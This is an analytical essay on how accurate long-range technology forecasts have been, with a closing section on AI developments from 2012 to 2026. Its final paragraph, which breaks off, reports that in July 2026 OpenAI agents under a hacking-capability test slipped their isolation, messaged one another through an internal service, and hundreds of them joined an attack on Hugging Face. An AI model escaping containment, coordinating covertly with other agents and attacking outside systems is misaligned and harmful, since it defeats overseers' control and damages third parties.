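| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Programs able to attempt such tests in words and pictures only in the 2020s | Wrong timing |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No fusion power station by 2025 | Effect that never came |
| Rockets driven by nuclear reactors | By 1984 | Ground tests; the US cancelled its programme in 1973 | Effect that never came |

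These seven forecasts are not a representative sample of the study, but they show that agreement among experts gives little protection against error. Three-quarters of the science panel predicted fusion by 2000. The two successes required people to connect existing machines, whereas translation required a machine to do something that people do easily but cannot fully explain. In 1966 an American government committee found that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people.

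The method also discarded some good ideas. An early automation questionnaire in 1963 included fast pocket-sized computers and a permanent telephone number for each person. Both ideas anticipated features of the mobile phone, but neither is among the 25 developments in the panel's final chart. Gordon and Helmer regretted that they had not pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. They also warned that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected", since it mostly estimates dates for events that people can already imagine.

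One of their respondents raised an older difficulty, Merton's prediction that changes what it predicts. Gordon and Helmer answered it with a small piece of mathematics. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of an event if forecasters announce that its probability is $x$. A forecast is consistent if

$$f(x_0) = x_0$$

Suppose that a war has a 30% chance if nobody announces a forecast, and that frightened governments cut the risk by half a point for every percentage point announced. The risk after a forecast of $x$ is then $f(x) = 0.3 - 0.5x$ over the range that matters, so a forecast of 20% is correct, because announcing it lowers the risk from 30% to 20%. The forecaster can therefore be honest and correct if he knows how people will react, which is usually harder to know than the risk itself.

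### The Office of Technology Assessment

Gordon and Helmer ran their forecast as an experiment, while the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the effects of technology for the US Congress for more than two decades. Congress created the OTA in 1972, soon after a long fight over public money for a supersonic airliner, when members wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch or manufacturers.

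A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided whether the office should take it on. The staff then recruited an outside advisory panel, which might include manufacturers, trade unionists, academics and critics of the technology. The panel did not have to reach a consensus. Staff and contractors wrote a draft, sent it to outside reviewers and revised it. The finished report described several policies and the probable results of each, and left the choice to Congress. The process commonly took a year or two.

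In August 1982 the OTA published *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service*. The ARPANET had carried mail for eleven years by then, and companies were selling message services. The Postal Service had started its own, E-COM, in January. A business sent its text to a post office by computer, and the post office printed it and delivered it in an envelope. The OTA's staff estimated how fast electronic messages and payments would replace letters, bills and cheques. They expected ordinary mail to peak within about ten years and decline during the 1990s, and advised Congress to consider early how this would affect postage rates and postal workers.

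E-COM closed in 1985, but ordinary mail kept growing. The Postal Service carried about 114 billion items in 1982 and 208 billion in 2000. Volume peaked at 213 billion in 2006 and fell to about 116 billion by 2023. The OTA correctly predicted the decline and its cause, but expected it roughly fifteen years too soon.

The delay occurred partly because most households had no electronic mail until the late 1990s. But computers also increased the use of paper. The historian Edward Tenner describes a similar error in an interview, Invention & Technology's *Why Things Bite Back*. Forecasters had expected networked personal computers to produce a "paperless office". Instead, people wrote longer documents, found them tiring to read on a screen and printed them. They also kept paper copies because they did not trust their backup tapes. Printer makers, who were also promoting the new office, had a strong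 incentive to make printing faster. Advertisers likewise used computers to print and address more post, and the volume of advertising mail more than doubled between 1982 and 2000.

The OTA asked Congress to watch the volume of mail and prepare for a decline. This required little and was still good advice when the decline finally came. The OTA did not ask anyone to close sorting offices, and a postal manager who had done so in 1990 because of the forecast would have regretted it.

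The Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and in 1995 they withdrew the OTA's funding. The office cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of what Congress spent on itself. Its critics complained that reports arrived after the votes they were supposed to inform, and that other bodies could do the work. The debate hardly touched on whether its forecasts had been accurate. Some Republicans also resented a 1984 paper for the OTA, in which the physicist Ashton Carter wrote that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles, which President Reagan wanted, was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Defense Department had demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the OTA had outside experts review it and stood by it. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, led an attempt to save the office, but it closed in September 1995.

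### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, of Aston University in Birmingham, doubted that better forecasting could solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

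The second difficulty arises because, once a technology is in use, firms build factories for it, workers train for it, and engineers design other machines to fit it. The ARPANET's loose access rules were very easy to change when it had four sites. By 1988, when Robert Morris released his program, tens of thousands of computers relied on software whose programmers had assumed that other users meant no harm.

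Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct instead of relying on foresight. The people in charge should be able to discover a mistake quickly and correct it cheaply. He therefore preferred small units to large ones and short building times to long ones, even at a higher price.

Suppose that an electricity company thinks it may need another 1,000 megawatts within ten years. It can order one large power station now for £1,000 million, or build up to ten small ones, one at a time as demand appears, for £120 million each. If demand grows as expected, the small stations cost £1,200 million and the large one was the better buy. If the company turns out to need only 400 megawatts, it stops after four small stations and has spent £480 million. With a probability $p$ that the full demand appears, the small stations are cheaper on average when

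$$1200p + 480(1-p) < 1000$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 0.72. The company has to be nearly three-quarters sure of its forecast before the large station is worth ordering.

This advice is easier to follow for power stations than for computer network standards. Nobody can introduce a common standard in ten separate pieces, because it is useful only if everyone adopts the same one. The ARPANET's designers did something similar by using separate switching computers, which they could correct without changing the hosts.

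The main objection to Collingridge is that some harmful effects can be known early. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from petrol would poison the public so gradually that the fuel would be in general use before anyone noticed. The United States began to remove the lead in the 1970s. Willis Ware warned about shared computers before the ARPANET existed, and the 1948 conference on safety at sea warned captains about relying on radar in fog. In these cases somebody knew of the danger, but other people had reasons not to act on that knowledge.

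Collingridge could reply that early warnings are common and many turn out to be false. In 1925 nobody could measure what decades of exposure to small amounts of lead would do, so Henderson's opponents could honestly call his fear unproven. The reply is weaker against Ware's warning, because anyone who examined the design of a shared computer could see the openings he described without waiting for them to cause harm.

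Controlling a technology late can be easier than Collingridge suggested. Chlorofluorocarbons had been in use for some forty years when chemists identified their danger to the ozone layer in 1974. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, and industry replaced most of them within about a decade, largely because chemical companies could make substitutes.

### Rosenberg on why uses are hard to foresee

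Collingridge was mainly concerned with harm. Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian at Stanford University, asked why people who know an invention well so often fail to foresee its uses. He collected his answers in the essay "Uncertainty and Technological Change" (1996).

Inventions are crude when they first appear, and people judge them by what they can do at the time. The microwave oven is a good example, because E. W. Herold made a pessimistic forecast about it while ovens were still bulky and expensive.

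An invention may also depend on others that do not exist yet. One example in Tenner's interview is the Rolamite, a switch made of two rollers and a flexible band, which Donald Wilkes invented at Sandia Laboratories in the 1960s. Cars had no air bags then, but when manufacturers later needed a cheap device to sense a crash, the Rolamite worked better than anything else. Tenner reports that nearly every air bag came to contain one.

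Rosenberg also thought that people tend to see a new invention as a replacement for something old. With E-COM, for example, the Postal Service treated electronic mail as a faster way to deliver paper letters. But this habit is not always a mistake. Doctors adopted cobalt-60 as a replacement for radium and X-ray machines, and it proved useful in that role.

His remaining reason is that an invention often gains most of its value as part of a larger system that nobody has yet designed. Mail on the ARPANET only partly supports this, because Roberts was designing the larger system himself in 1967 and knew that it could carry messages, but still ranked them low.

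Rosenberg's reasons explain past failures of foresight but are less useful for forecasting, because they apply equally to inventions that found few uses. In the 1960s the engineering press and the *New York Times* expected great things of the Rolamite, and Wilkes left his job to found a company based on it. One engineer called it the second-best way to do everything. Microprocessors took over the more sophisticated work that Wilkes had hoped it would do, and it cost too much to make accurately for simple jobs. Besides air bags, Tenner found only two important uses for it, in a postal scale and in thermonuclear weapons.

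## How old forecasts score

In *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, Nathan Rosenberg argues from inventions that had surprised people, including the telephone, the radio, the laser and the steam engine. He says the future of most major twentieth-century inventions was "obviously not obvious" to people at the time. But he chose these examples because people had misjudged them, so they cannot show how often people misjudge inventions. Radar, radioisotopes, time-sharing and the ARPANET are also weak evidence, since people still write about them partly because each turned into something its sponsor had not paid for.

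An article on famous wrong predictions in Quartz, an online business magazine, concludes that experts usually get the direction of change right but the pace, the main uses and the social consequences wrong. That may be true, but the article's list can't establish it because it leaves out every expert who was right.

### Four surprises out of twenty

Suppose engineers introduced 200 technologies in some period. Somebody predicted the most important later use of each of 180 of them, but nobody did so for the other 20. A historian picks four of those 20 and writes a book about them.

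All four cases in the book are surprises. They would also have been surprises if the 20 had come from 40 technologies, or from 20,000. The historian was certain to find four surprises however common or rare surprises were, so a reader who thought them rare before opening the book has no reason to change his mind. If the historian had instead drawn four of the 200 at random, the probability that all four were surprises would have been

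$$\frac{20}{200}\times\frac{19}{199}\times\frac{18}{198}\times\frac{17}{197}\approx\frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

and there would have been a 65% chance of finding no surprise at all. Four surprises in a random draw would be strong evidence that surprises are common.

The book disproves the claim that somebody always foresees the main use, and it can describe how particular surprises came about, but it is a poor guide to what causes them. If the armed forces paid for all four technologies, for example, the historian might blame military secrecy. But if the armed forces paid for 18 of the 20 surprises and also for 162 of the other 180, the share is 90% in both groups, and military funding does not help predict a surprise. The historian can find this out only by studying the 180.

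In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal. People who trust forecasts picked old ones that look prescient, while sceptics picked ones that failed badly. He studied the question for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that has to make long-range forecasts of its own.

### Hindsight

In 1972, before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the visits they asked the students to recall their answers. Most recalled higher probabilities than they had given for the events that had happened.

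If people misremember their own forecasts in this way, they are unlikely to judge other people's fairly. Once the outcome is known, the right answer seems obvious, so wrong forecasts look careless and correct ones look trivial. Hindsight may distort the judgment that someone at Brookhaven could have worked out the medical value of technetium-99m in 1958. That judgment is safer than most of its kind, because Powell Richards did work it out by 1960, before he could know the outcome.

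A researcher can remove part of the problem by first collecting every forecast that meets some rule and only then checking what happened. A study that does this for a particular technology is called a retrospective technology assessment.

### The telephone and the internet

The model for such studies is the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1983 book on the telephone. He collected 186 predictions spanning 65 years, as Book and Frontani report in *Forecasting the Internet*. He wanted to know which ways of forecasting had worked, and found that the best forecasters had considered the technology and its market together. But he had only the predictions that people had recorded, and he did not look for effects that nobody had predicted.

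Constance Book and Michael Frontani, of Elon University in North Carolina, applied Pool's method to the internet in 2002. They and their students gathered 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, mainly from the *New York Times* and *Wired* magazine. Like Pool, they separated predictions of how people would use the technology from predictions of how it would change society. They did not grade the predictions because most were too vague. An Elon University database includes a similarly vague prediction from 1992 by the writer Howard Rheingold. He thought people might use computer networks "in ways never intended or foreseen" by the inventors, a claim that no later event could have disproved.

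A few of the predictions included numbers. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000. Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, said in 1994 that there would be 300 million by the end of the decade. Roughly 400 million people were online in 2000, so Cerf was close. The number reached a billion in about 2005, about five years later than Negroponte guessed.

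Book and Frontani also listed what was missing from the predictions. Hardly any mentioned advertising, and only one mentioned junk mail, which it expected software to control. Jon Postel had written about junk mail in 1975. They add that no one predicted the Postal Service's financial crisis, but the Office of Technology Assessment had advised Congress in 1982 to prepare for a decline in mail. Two years of press cuttings cannot show that nobody foresaw an effect. They also cannot support the study's conclusion that the successful predictions "far outweigh what is absent", because the researchers had scored neither the successes nor the omissions.

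### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with scientific and industrial experience grade each forecast. The grades were 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"), according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

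The judges passed about 45% of the forecasts on the list. They gave the highest grades to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest graded.

The passing grade was strict. If seven judges said "Okay" and the eighth said "Not Yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. But a forecast passed if half the judges said "Bingo" and half said "Not Yet". The judges disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

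About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*). Albright's explanation was that by 1967 computing had been getting cheaper and more powerful for years, so a forecaster only had to assume that the trend would continue; hibernation had no comparable trend.

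Herman Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser found a more charitable reading of this remark hard to defend. The book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought each of the first hundred innovations likelier than that. If so, they were far too confident.

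### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to test that claim on Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because of their forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions it found.

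Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives totals for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and separate figures for those about technology alone. Subtracting the technology figures from the totals leaves the predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| Correct predictions | Technology alone | Technology with the economy or culture |
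|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers' forecasts were less accurate when they depended on how people would behave. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and look at photographs on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

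The table leaves out 69 predictions that Arb found ambiguous. Counting them all as wrong would lower the overall success rate from 44% to 37%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how surprising it would have been when the author made it, and hindsight could have biased those ratings. Arb rated 17 of Heinlein's gradable predictions as difficult, and one of them was correct.

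Leech (2022) concluded for Arb, in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky called the record "fine". He thinks people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and merely state them too confidently. That is a reasonable defence, but whether such a record is good enough depends on the decision. A company that has to be 72% sure before it orders a large power station should not order one because of a forecast from Herman Kahn's list, but a government could decide to keep watch for a new danger with much less certainty.

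In January 2025, Spicer reported promising early results from automating parts of Arb's method (*Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*). If the automation works, researchers could score many more than three forecasters.

### 76% or 14%

Kott and Perconti reported the most encouraging result. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a policy book and an adventure novel. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded them on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors averaged 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, but those about weapons fired at a visible target averaged only 0.50.

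That last figure is partly due to which forecasts happened to be in the sample. One of the nine said that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another said that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would carry laser weapons. Two others contradict each other in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be right, so the group could not have scored above 0.78.

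Kott and Perconti also cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference comes from the scoring rules. Under Fye's rule, the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. A device predicted in 2000 for 2020 had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. If it arrived in 2005, it would count as a failure for Fye but a success for Kott and Perconti, who asked only whether it existed by 2020. They accepted a tested system, a commercial product or even an experimental one in use, in any technologically developed country.

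They had also removed forecasts too vague to grade, which probably raised the score. But they deleted the forecasters' caveats, so a forecast that a device might exist if research went well became a forecast that it would exist. This made the forecasters look more certain than they had been and probably lowered the score.

Kott was chief scientist of the Army's research laboratory and Perconti its director, so both had an interest in showing that forecasts can guide research spending. Their most generous measure counted a forecast as correct if research in its area had advanced and was still continuing, and 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) met it. Under this measure, a forecast about a weapon that nobody has managed to build can count as correct as long as the research is still funded.

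### Four scores for one futurist

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted very rapid progress in computing since the 1980s, and his admirers say 86% of his predictions were right. The programmer Dan Luu rated 7% of the same predictions as right, so the difference comes from how they were judged.

Karnofsky cites two more systematic checks of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false. Of his predictions for 2019, 52% were flatly false, and false or weakly false ones outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The longer time span probably explains some of the decline.

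Luu took his futurists from a Wikipedia list, and all of them did badly. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* summarised him as concluding that their record is "overall quite bad", contrary to what Karnofsky and Arb had found. Luu then compared them with people whose forecasts had held up, and concluded that deep knowledge of a subject helps. This second step is weaker because, as he acknowledged, he chose these people from memory. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had a perfect score, mostly from betting against other people's bold predictions.

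Older evidence also goes against Luu on expertise. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes and found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specialists in a field did no better than anyone else.

### Wording and difficulty

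Judges have the most freedom when a forecast's wording is vague. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer's panel expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that this came true in different decades depending on whether it means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. On a generous reading, the Dialog search service of 1972 fulfilled the forecast. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 needs no such interpretation. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high, though a judge who can only mark it right or wrong still has to decide how much error to allow.

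The difficulty of the questions can change a score even more. Suppose two equally skilled forecasters each get 95% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right. The first answers 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones and scores 80%, while the second answers 20 easy and 80 hard and scores 35%.

Allowing for the difficulty of forecasts requires something to compare the score with. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts by giving them fixed answers to choose from, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Someone answering at random would be right a third of the time, and he could measure the experts against that. Nobody can say how often a random guesser would have predicted satellite broadcasting. A poll of educated people in 1967 would have given Albright something to compare with his 45%, but no such poll exists.

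### Capability, date, use and social effect

The scores mostly concern forecasts of what engineers would be able to build. Kott and Perconti tested almost nothing else, and deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted a device because adoption depends on wars and politics. Albright's list also consists largely of capabilities, with a few uses. For capabilities, the evidence supports the rough conclusion that thoughtful people get about half of their long-range forecasts right, and more where a steady trend is already visible.

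Researchers have studied the accuracy of predicted dates less. Most scorers set one deadline and did not measure how early or late the event came. Fye and colleagues did, and their 14% figure suggests that people are much worse at predicting when a device will appear than which device will appear.

Only two rough comparisons cover predictions of social effects. Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and the three science fiction writers did worse when their predictions involved the economy or culture.

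The evidence hardly covers predictions of how a technology would be used. Pool, Book and Frontani catalogued such predictions, but Book and Frontani did not grade theirs, and the other scorers did not separate uses from capabilities or social effects. Yet with radar and the ARPANET, people misjudged uses more often than anything else.

Any study that starts from forecasts also misses the uses nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work and of the field. The Joint Board's 1945 chapter on radar would have scored well with most of these judges, because most of what it predicted came about and they would not have counted the six later uses it missed.

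## AI: what was expected and what happened, 2012 to 2026

Most modern AI runs on a kind of chip that engineers first designed for computer games. On 8 November 2006, NVIDIA launched a graphics processor, the GeForce 8800. In the announcement, NVIDIA (2006) promised to turn the PC into "the definitive gaming platform". The company expected to sell the chip first to "hardcore gamers", on cards costing $599 or $449, according to *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (Associated Press, 2006).

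On the same day NVIDIA introduced CUDA, software that let programmers use the chip for work other than graphics. NVIDIA (2006) named product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses. Three months later NVIDIA (2007) named seismic surveys for oil and gas, bioscience and financial modelling. *nVidia DirectX 10 Graphics Cards Do CPU Work* (BetaNews, 2006) reported that laboratories and hobbyists were already using graphics chips for numerical calculations, so the company was partly following its customers. None of NVIDIA's announcements mentioned neural networks.

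### Why a games chip suits a neural network

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer turns a list of inputs $x_j$ into outputs

$$y_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f$ is a simple fixed function and the weights $w_{ij}$ and $b_i$ are the parameters that training adjusts. No output in a layer depends on another output in the same layer, so a machine with many small processors can calculate them all at once. Graphics chips have many small processors because the colour of one pixel can usually be worked out without knowing the colour of the next. The GeForce 8800 had 128 of them, when an ordinary desktop processor had two or four.

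Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, wrote that graphics processors could "revolutionize" the use of one family of neural networks. The networks they found in recent papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted 100 million. Copying data to and from the graphics card took up much of the time, so they kept the parameters on the card throughout training and sent the training examples in large batches. On their largest networks, the card was about 70 times faster than a dual-core processor, cutting training from several weeks to about a day.

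The 2009 team was not the first to run neural networks on graphics chips. In October 2006, a month before NVIDIA announced CUDA, Microsoft researchers reported that their network for reading handwriting ran three to four times faster on a graphics chip. But researchers did not all switch at once, and neither did Andrew Ng, the senior member of the 2009 team. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes how he and colleagues at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, Ng's group at Stanford trained a network of that size on three machines with graphics chips.

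In March 2012 NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2012), its annual filing for investors, named supercomputing centres and oil exploration as the main successes of its computing chips, followed by drug discovery, weather simulation and the pricing of derivatives. The next month, in a letter to shareholders printed in NVIDIA's *2012 Annual Review*, the chief executive, Jensen Huang, counted more than 80 applications that used the chips. Neither the filing nor the letter mentioned neural networks. Huang expected that "data centers for consumer cloud services will come next", but thought the chips would help them deliver graphics.

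That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a contest for labelling photographs. They had trained a network of 60 million parameters for five to six days on two NVIDIA GeForce graphics cards. The network's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Other researchers soon copied the method and the hardware. NVIDIA's revenue was $4.0 billion in the year before the contest. In the year to January 2025 it was $130.5 billion, of which $115 billion came from data centres, mostly for AI.

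Huang identified the right customers but misjudged what they would want. NVIDIA's annual filing doesn't mention neural networks, but this is weak evidence that the company overlooked them, because annual filings mainly describe existing markets. Still, anyone at NVIDIA who looked could have found published work on using GPUs for neural networks.

### From translation to code

Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in "Attention Is All You Need" (June 2017). They built it for translation. Earlier systems read a sentence one word at a time, which left most of a graphics chip idle. A transformer handles all the words together. For each word $i$ it calculates three lists of numbers, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then replaces the word's representation with a weighted average of the values:

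$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", a trained network can give "cup" a large weight when processing "it".

The Google researchers knew that nothing in the formula is specific to translation. They also tried the transformer on grammatical analysis, and wrote that they planned to extend it to images, audio and video. Transformers were later used for all three. The researchers did not mention what became the main use, a program that continues any text and can therefore answer questions, summarise and converse. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, was working towards that within a year. In June 2018 it trained a transformer to predict the next word and showed that the result could be adapted to many language tasks.

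OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its much larger model of May 2020, put "code and writing auto-completion" first in its list of beneficial uses. Since 2019, a developer named Jacob Jackson had been selling a tool that used OpenAI's previous model to complete code. GPT-3 nevertheless has a reputation for having surprised its makers by writing code. In July 2020 another developer, Sharif Shameem, demonstrated that it could produce working web pages from plain descriptions, and the demonstration spread widely.

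OpenAI's researchers seem to have been surprised by how much GPT-3 could do without special training. A year later they reported that it could write simple programs, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. They then set it 164 programming problems. It solved none, while a version trained on public code solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt.

### ChatGPT as a research preview

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", to collect feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the *Atlantic* a year later that OpenAI staff had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. A million people signed up within five days. The bets are better evidence of what staff expected than most recollections, because they were made beforehand, but the published account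 of them is second-hand.

OpenAI's staff had some reason to expect little from the release of ChatGPT. Outside developers had been able to use similar models for months, and ChatGPT mainly added training in conversation and a free web page. The staff apparently judged the release by how much the model had improved, but the greater change was in how easily people could use it.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports more than 18 billion messages a week, about 26 per user, and says "few would have predicted" such a spread. That is plausible given the staff's bets, but nobody seems to have asked a wider group for predictions in 2022.

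According to OpenAI, its economists and outside academics carried out the usage study, which covered 1.5 million conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model classify the messages instead of reading them themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) prints the instructions for a classifier of this kind. The model sees a message and the ones before it, and must answer 1 if the message is probably part of someone's job and 0 if not. The examples include "Rewrite this HR complaint" for 1 and "does ice reduce pimples?" for 0. The classifier would probably mislabel the second question if a dermatologist's assistant asked it for work.

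Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Work messages also grew, but more slowly. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a small share. That share may understate how much language models are used for programming, because the study covered only the consumer product and many programmers use separate tools or their employers' accounts.

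### Company and comfort

OpenAI's 2022 announcement did not mention companionship or emotional support. Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression was a small share of use, but 1% of 18 billion weekly messages is 180 million, so a small share can still involve many people.

These shares are also hard to measure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its classifiers against people's judgments using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance. The classifier that separated work, coursework and personal use scored 0.82. The one that judged whether users were asking, doing or expressing scored 0.55, and only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressive really were. It may also have missed other expressive conversations. The classifiers in other studies may do better.

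*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and MIT with nearly 1,000 people. The researchers assigned some participants personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let a third group talk about anything. In the third group, the share of casual conversation and small talk grew most among heavier users. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the result cannot show whether heavy use leads to small talk or people who like to chat use ChatGPT more.

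People were already confiding in ChatGPT when OpenAI listed emotional reliance among the risks of a new voice model in August 2024. OpenAI could have known about this use before it launched ChatGPT, because Joseph Weizenbaum had described people confiding in ELIZA decades earlier.

An effect counts as important in the following table if it was common worldwide by 2025 among the public or the companies that build and use AI.

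| Early statement | Later effect | Who else foresaw it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA on CUDA, 2006 | Training neural networks | Microsoft researchers in 2006, Raina and colleagues in 2009 | Use not named |
| Google on the transformer, 2017 | General text systems | OpenAI by 2018 | Use not named, though images, audio and video were |
| OpenAI on GPT-3, 2020 | Writing code | Jackson in 2019 | No miss on the use |
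| OpenAI staff on ChatGPT, 2022 | Mass everyday use | Not clear | Wrong size |
| OpenAI on ChatGPT, 2022 | Companionship | Weizenbaum | Use not named |

### Forecasts of capability and of effects

Early forecasters of AI mostly overestimated how quickly it would progress. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that it took forty, and argues that such predictions were also promises that brought in military money. When the money ran out, Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum revived the funding in the 1980s by warning that Japan would develop AI first.

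Recent forecasters have more often underestimated progress in AI. In August 2021, professional forecasters hired by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, predicted the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their median forecast was about 13%, and the actual best score was 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked two groups how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with outstanding records put the chance at 2.3%, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level in July 2025.

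Some forecasts were still too high. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, expected AI agents to score 85% on a test of repairing real software by the middle of the year. The best published scores that August were about 75%.

AI's effects on work have been harder to predict than its test scores. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He was partly right about the technology. Within a few years programs matched radiologists in published tests of some narrow tasks, such as finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Demand for scans had kept rising, and radiologists also choose which scans to do, consult other doctors and take responsibility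 for the diagnosis.

Broader job forecasts are difficult to grade. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two, so the deadline could be as late as 2033. The evidence also depends on which workers researchers study, because an average over all ages can hide a change among people just starting work. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The same year Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

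### The break-in at Hugging Face

All these effects came from people finding uses for a technology. In July 2026, AI systems under test produced an effect that nobody had asked for. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, and intended to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal service that supplied software. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

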